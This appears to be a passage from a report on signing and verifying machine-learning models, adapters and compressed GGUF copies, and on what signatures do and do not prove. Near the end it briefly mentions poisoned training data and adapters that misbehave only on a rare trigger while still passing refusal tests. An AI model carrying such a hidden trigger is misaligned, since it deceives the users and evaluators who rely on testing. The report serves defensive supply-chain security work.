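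NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks downloaded files against their expected hashes, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate procedure. The user has to find the model's profile and version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run the verification command. IBM's procedure takes less work, but users still have to enter the IBM email address they expect to find in the signature.

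Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each commit with a long-lived key. Meiklejohn and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, report that fewer than 2% of models on the hub were signed this way. According to a reply in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the hub had no public page for finding an uploader's key. Someone who checked a commit on their own computer could therefore get a different result from the one shown on the website.

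There is only weak evidence that signing is a normal part of uploading to Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that the partners integrated signing into Kaggle, but also describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. HiddenLayer lists Kaggle among the hubs that are "actively adopting" the signing format.

The OpenSSF format can cover adapters and steering vectors because the tool signs any folder of files, but none of these programs is aimed at them, and none of the eight steering libraries in the October 2026 audit checked a signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that software may combine models, adapters and prompt templates from different parties while it runs. A user can verify the signatures on a base model and two adapters and still have no evidence that anyone has tested all three together.

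### Four cases

| What happened | Is the signature valid? | How signing helps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a file after release | No | The user finds out before loading the file |
| A look-alike account published a fake | Yes, under the impostor's identity | Only if the user knows the real publisher's identity |
| A thief took over the publisher's signing account | Yes, under the real identity | The owner may find an unexpected entry in the log |
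| A publisher knowingly signed a harmful adapter | Yes | It gives no warning, but leaves a name attached |

An attacker who controls the storage can alter a file and delete its signature, so the user's software has to reject files with no signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, also warns that the attacker can substitute an older version that the publisher signed. If that version had a flaw, the user's software would still accept it because the signature is valid. Pinning the exact version prevents this.

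A look-alike account can sign its fakes as easily as anyone else. To verify a Sigstore signature, the OpenSSF tool requires the user to enter the signer's expected identity. Entering OpenAI's real signing identity would expose a fake Privacy Filter. But a user who doesn't know that identity will probably look for it on the model card, which the impostor wrote. The user needs to get it from somewhere else, such as the company's website.

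How much a thief can do with a stolen account depends on where the signing happens. If the publisher signs with a Google account before uploading, a leaked Hugging Face token isn't enough to produce a valid signature. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub signs each upload automatically using the uploader's hub identity. This is much more convenient, but anyone who can upload from the account can also get a signature. A hub that signs this way must also keep the new owner of an abandoned account name from inheriting the old owner's identity.

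The Rekor log may reveal the theft afterwards if the owner monitors it. A large company can automate this, but a hobbyist is unlikely to check the log. Some users may already have run the file by the time the owner discovers the theft.

A signed file from a malicious publisher still passes every step of verification. The signature is much like the steering-vector certificate, which proved that the vector was calculated correctly but not that it was safe. The attached name can still help investigators find the publisher's other files, and it may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it would hardly deter the person behind an account like Mir2k, which was created days before the attack.

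### Hobbyists and anonymous accounts

Many people who share adapters use a pseudonym, and some have good reason to keep their real name private. Signing with a personal Google account could expose that name by permanently recording the account's email address in a public log. This matters most to people who publish uncensored models or other files that might embarrass them.

But a signature doesn't require a legal name. The Kaggle design identifies uploaders by their hub account, which can be under a pseudonym, and the OpenSSF format also accepts a key that the uploader creates alone. A user could then confirm that a new adapter comes from the same person as five earlier ones that worked well. For hobbyists, this is probably the most useful thing a signature can prove, though it helps little with an uploader's first file.

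Pseudonyms weaken accountability. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting someone who signs a false claim, but a dishonest uploader can open another account the same day.

### Will anyone check?

A signature protects only people who verify it, and signing has a discouraging record in other software. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that PyPI, the Python package site, stopped supporting an older kind of signature in 2023 because few publishers used it and many signatures couldn't be verified. PyPI has since adopted signed records based on Sigstore, according to the Sigstore project.

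Short-lived keys remove only part of the difficulty. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub discussions from 2021 to 2025 about five signing systems, including Sigstore. Many of the problems concerned command-line tools, setting rules about whom to trust, and verification itself. They conclude that these systems have moved the burden from managing keys to these other tasks. Because the data cover complaints, they don't show how many people skipped verification. Complaints about several of the tools fell over time.

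Kliukovkin writes that publishers have begun to sign models but that checking them at download "remains manual". The best solution is to make verification automatic. A Sigstore add-on, also sold as part of a Red Hat product, already does this on servers that an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on many servers, so that it would refuse to start a model if verification failed for any reason. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

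The check can add so little time to a download that speed is not a good reason to skip it. In Kliukovkin's tests on a 140 GB download, hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%. The tests didn't include checking the signature itself, which took about six milliseconds in measurements by Meiklejohn and colleagues.

A hub can also verify models for its users, as in the Kaggle prototype. This protects far more people, but they have to trust the hub again, because a "Signed" badge proves nothing if an attacker controls the hub's website.

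### Copies in other formats

Compressing a model changes its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. People who use llama.cpp mostly run compressed GGUF copies, often made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the copy, but the signature proves only who published it. It would be just as valid if they had tampered with the weights during compression.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether outsiders could check compressed copies of models by repeating the compression. It examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which had usable files. None recorded everything needed to reproduce a file exactly.

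The finding that no repository supplied all the required details makes the situation look worse than it is. The GGUF format has no field for one of those details, how the compression program was built, and no model card supplied it. The original weights and any calibration data used were available for 148 of the repositories. In a trial on four Qwen repositories, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After Liu and Tsai worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, how the uploader had compressed each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor.

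Compressing a model again to get an identical file is difficult mostly because of poor record-keeping. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting gave identical files on every type of machine they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure, though llama.cpp doesn't use it by default. They propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of the exact inputs and settings, so that anyone can repeat the work. This would expose a dishonest conversion but not a harmful original model, because an honest compression of harmful weights would also pass the check.

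An adapter's signature remains valid as long as the adapter stays in a separate file. Merging the adapter into the base model creates a new model that neither original signature covers, so whoever merged them has to sign it.

### False confidence

A signed model can be unsafe even if nobody has compromised the training systems, because the publisher may be dishonest or may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. A "Signed" badge is easy to misread as a safety rating, and some of the publicity encourages this. Google wrote in 2025 that signing and checking at every stage "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided that the training systems have not been compromised.

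In 2020 attackers inserted malware into an official update from the software company SolarWinds. The update carried the company's valid signature, so customers who checked the signature had no warning.

Supporters of signing mostly accept this limit. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature gives no information about what a model does, and warn against letting signing become a box-ticking exercise. CoSAI tells publishers to combine signing with testing and suggests that other organisations could sign their own claims about a model. For instance, a hub or an independent laboratory could test an adapter's refusals and sign the score together with the adapter's hash. Users would then know which file had been tested, which an ordinary model card can't prove. But the score would be only as reliable as the test, and an adapter that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger could still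 pass.
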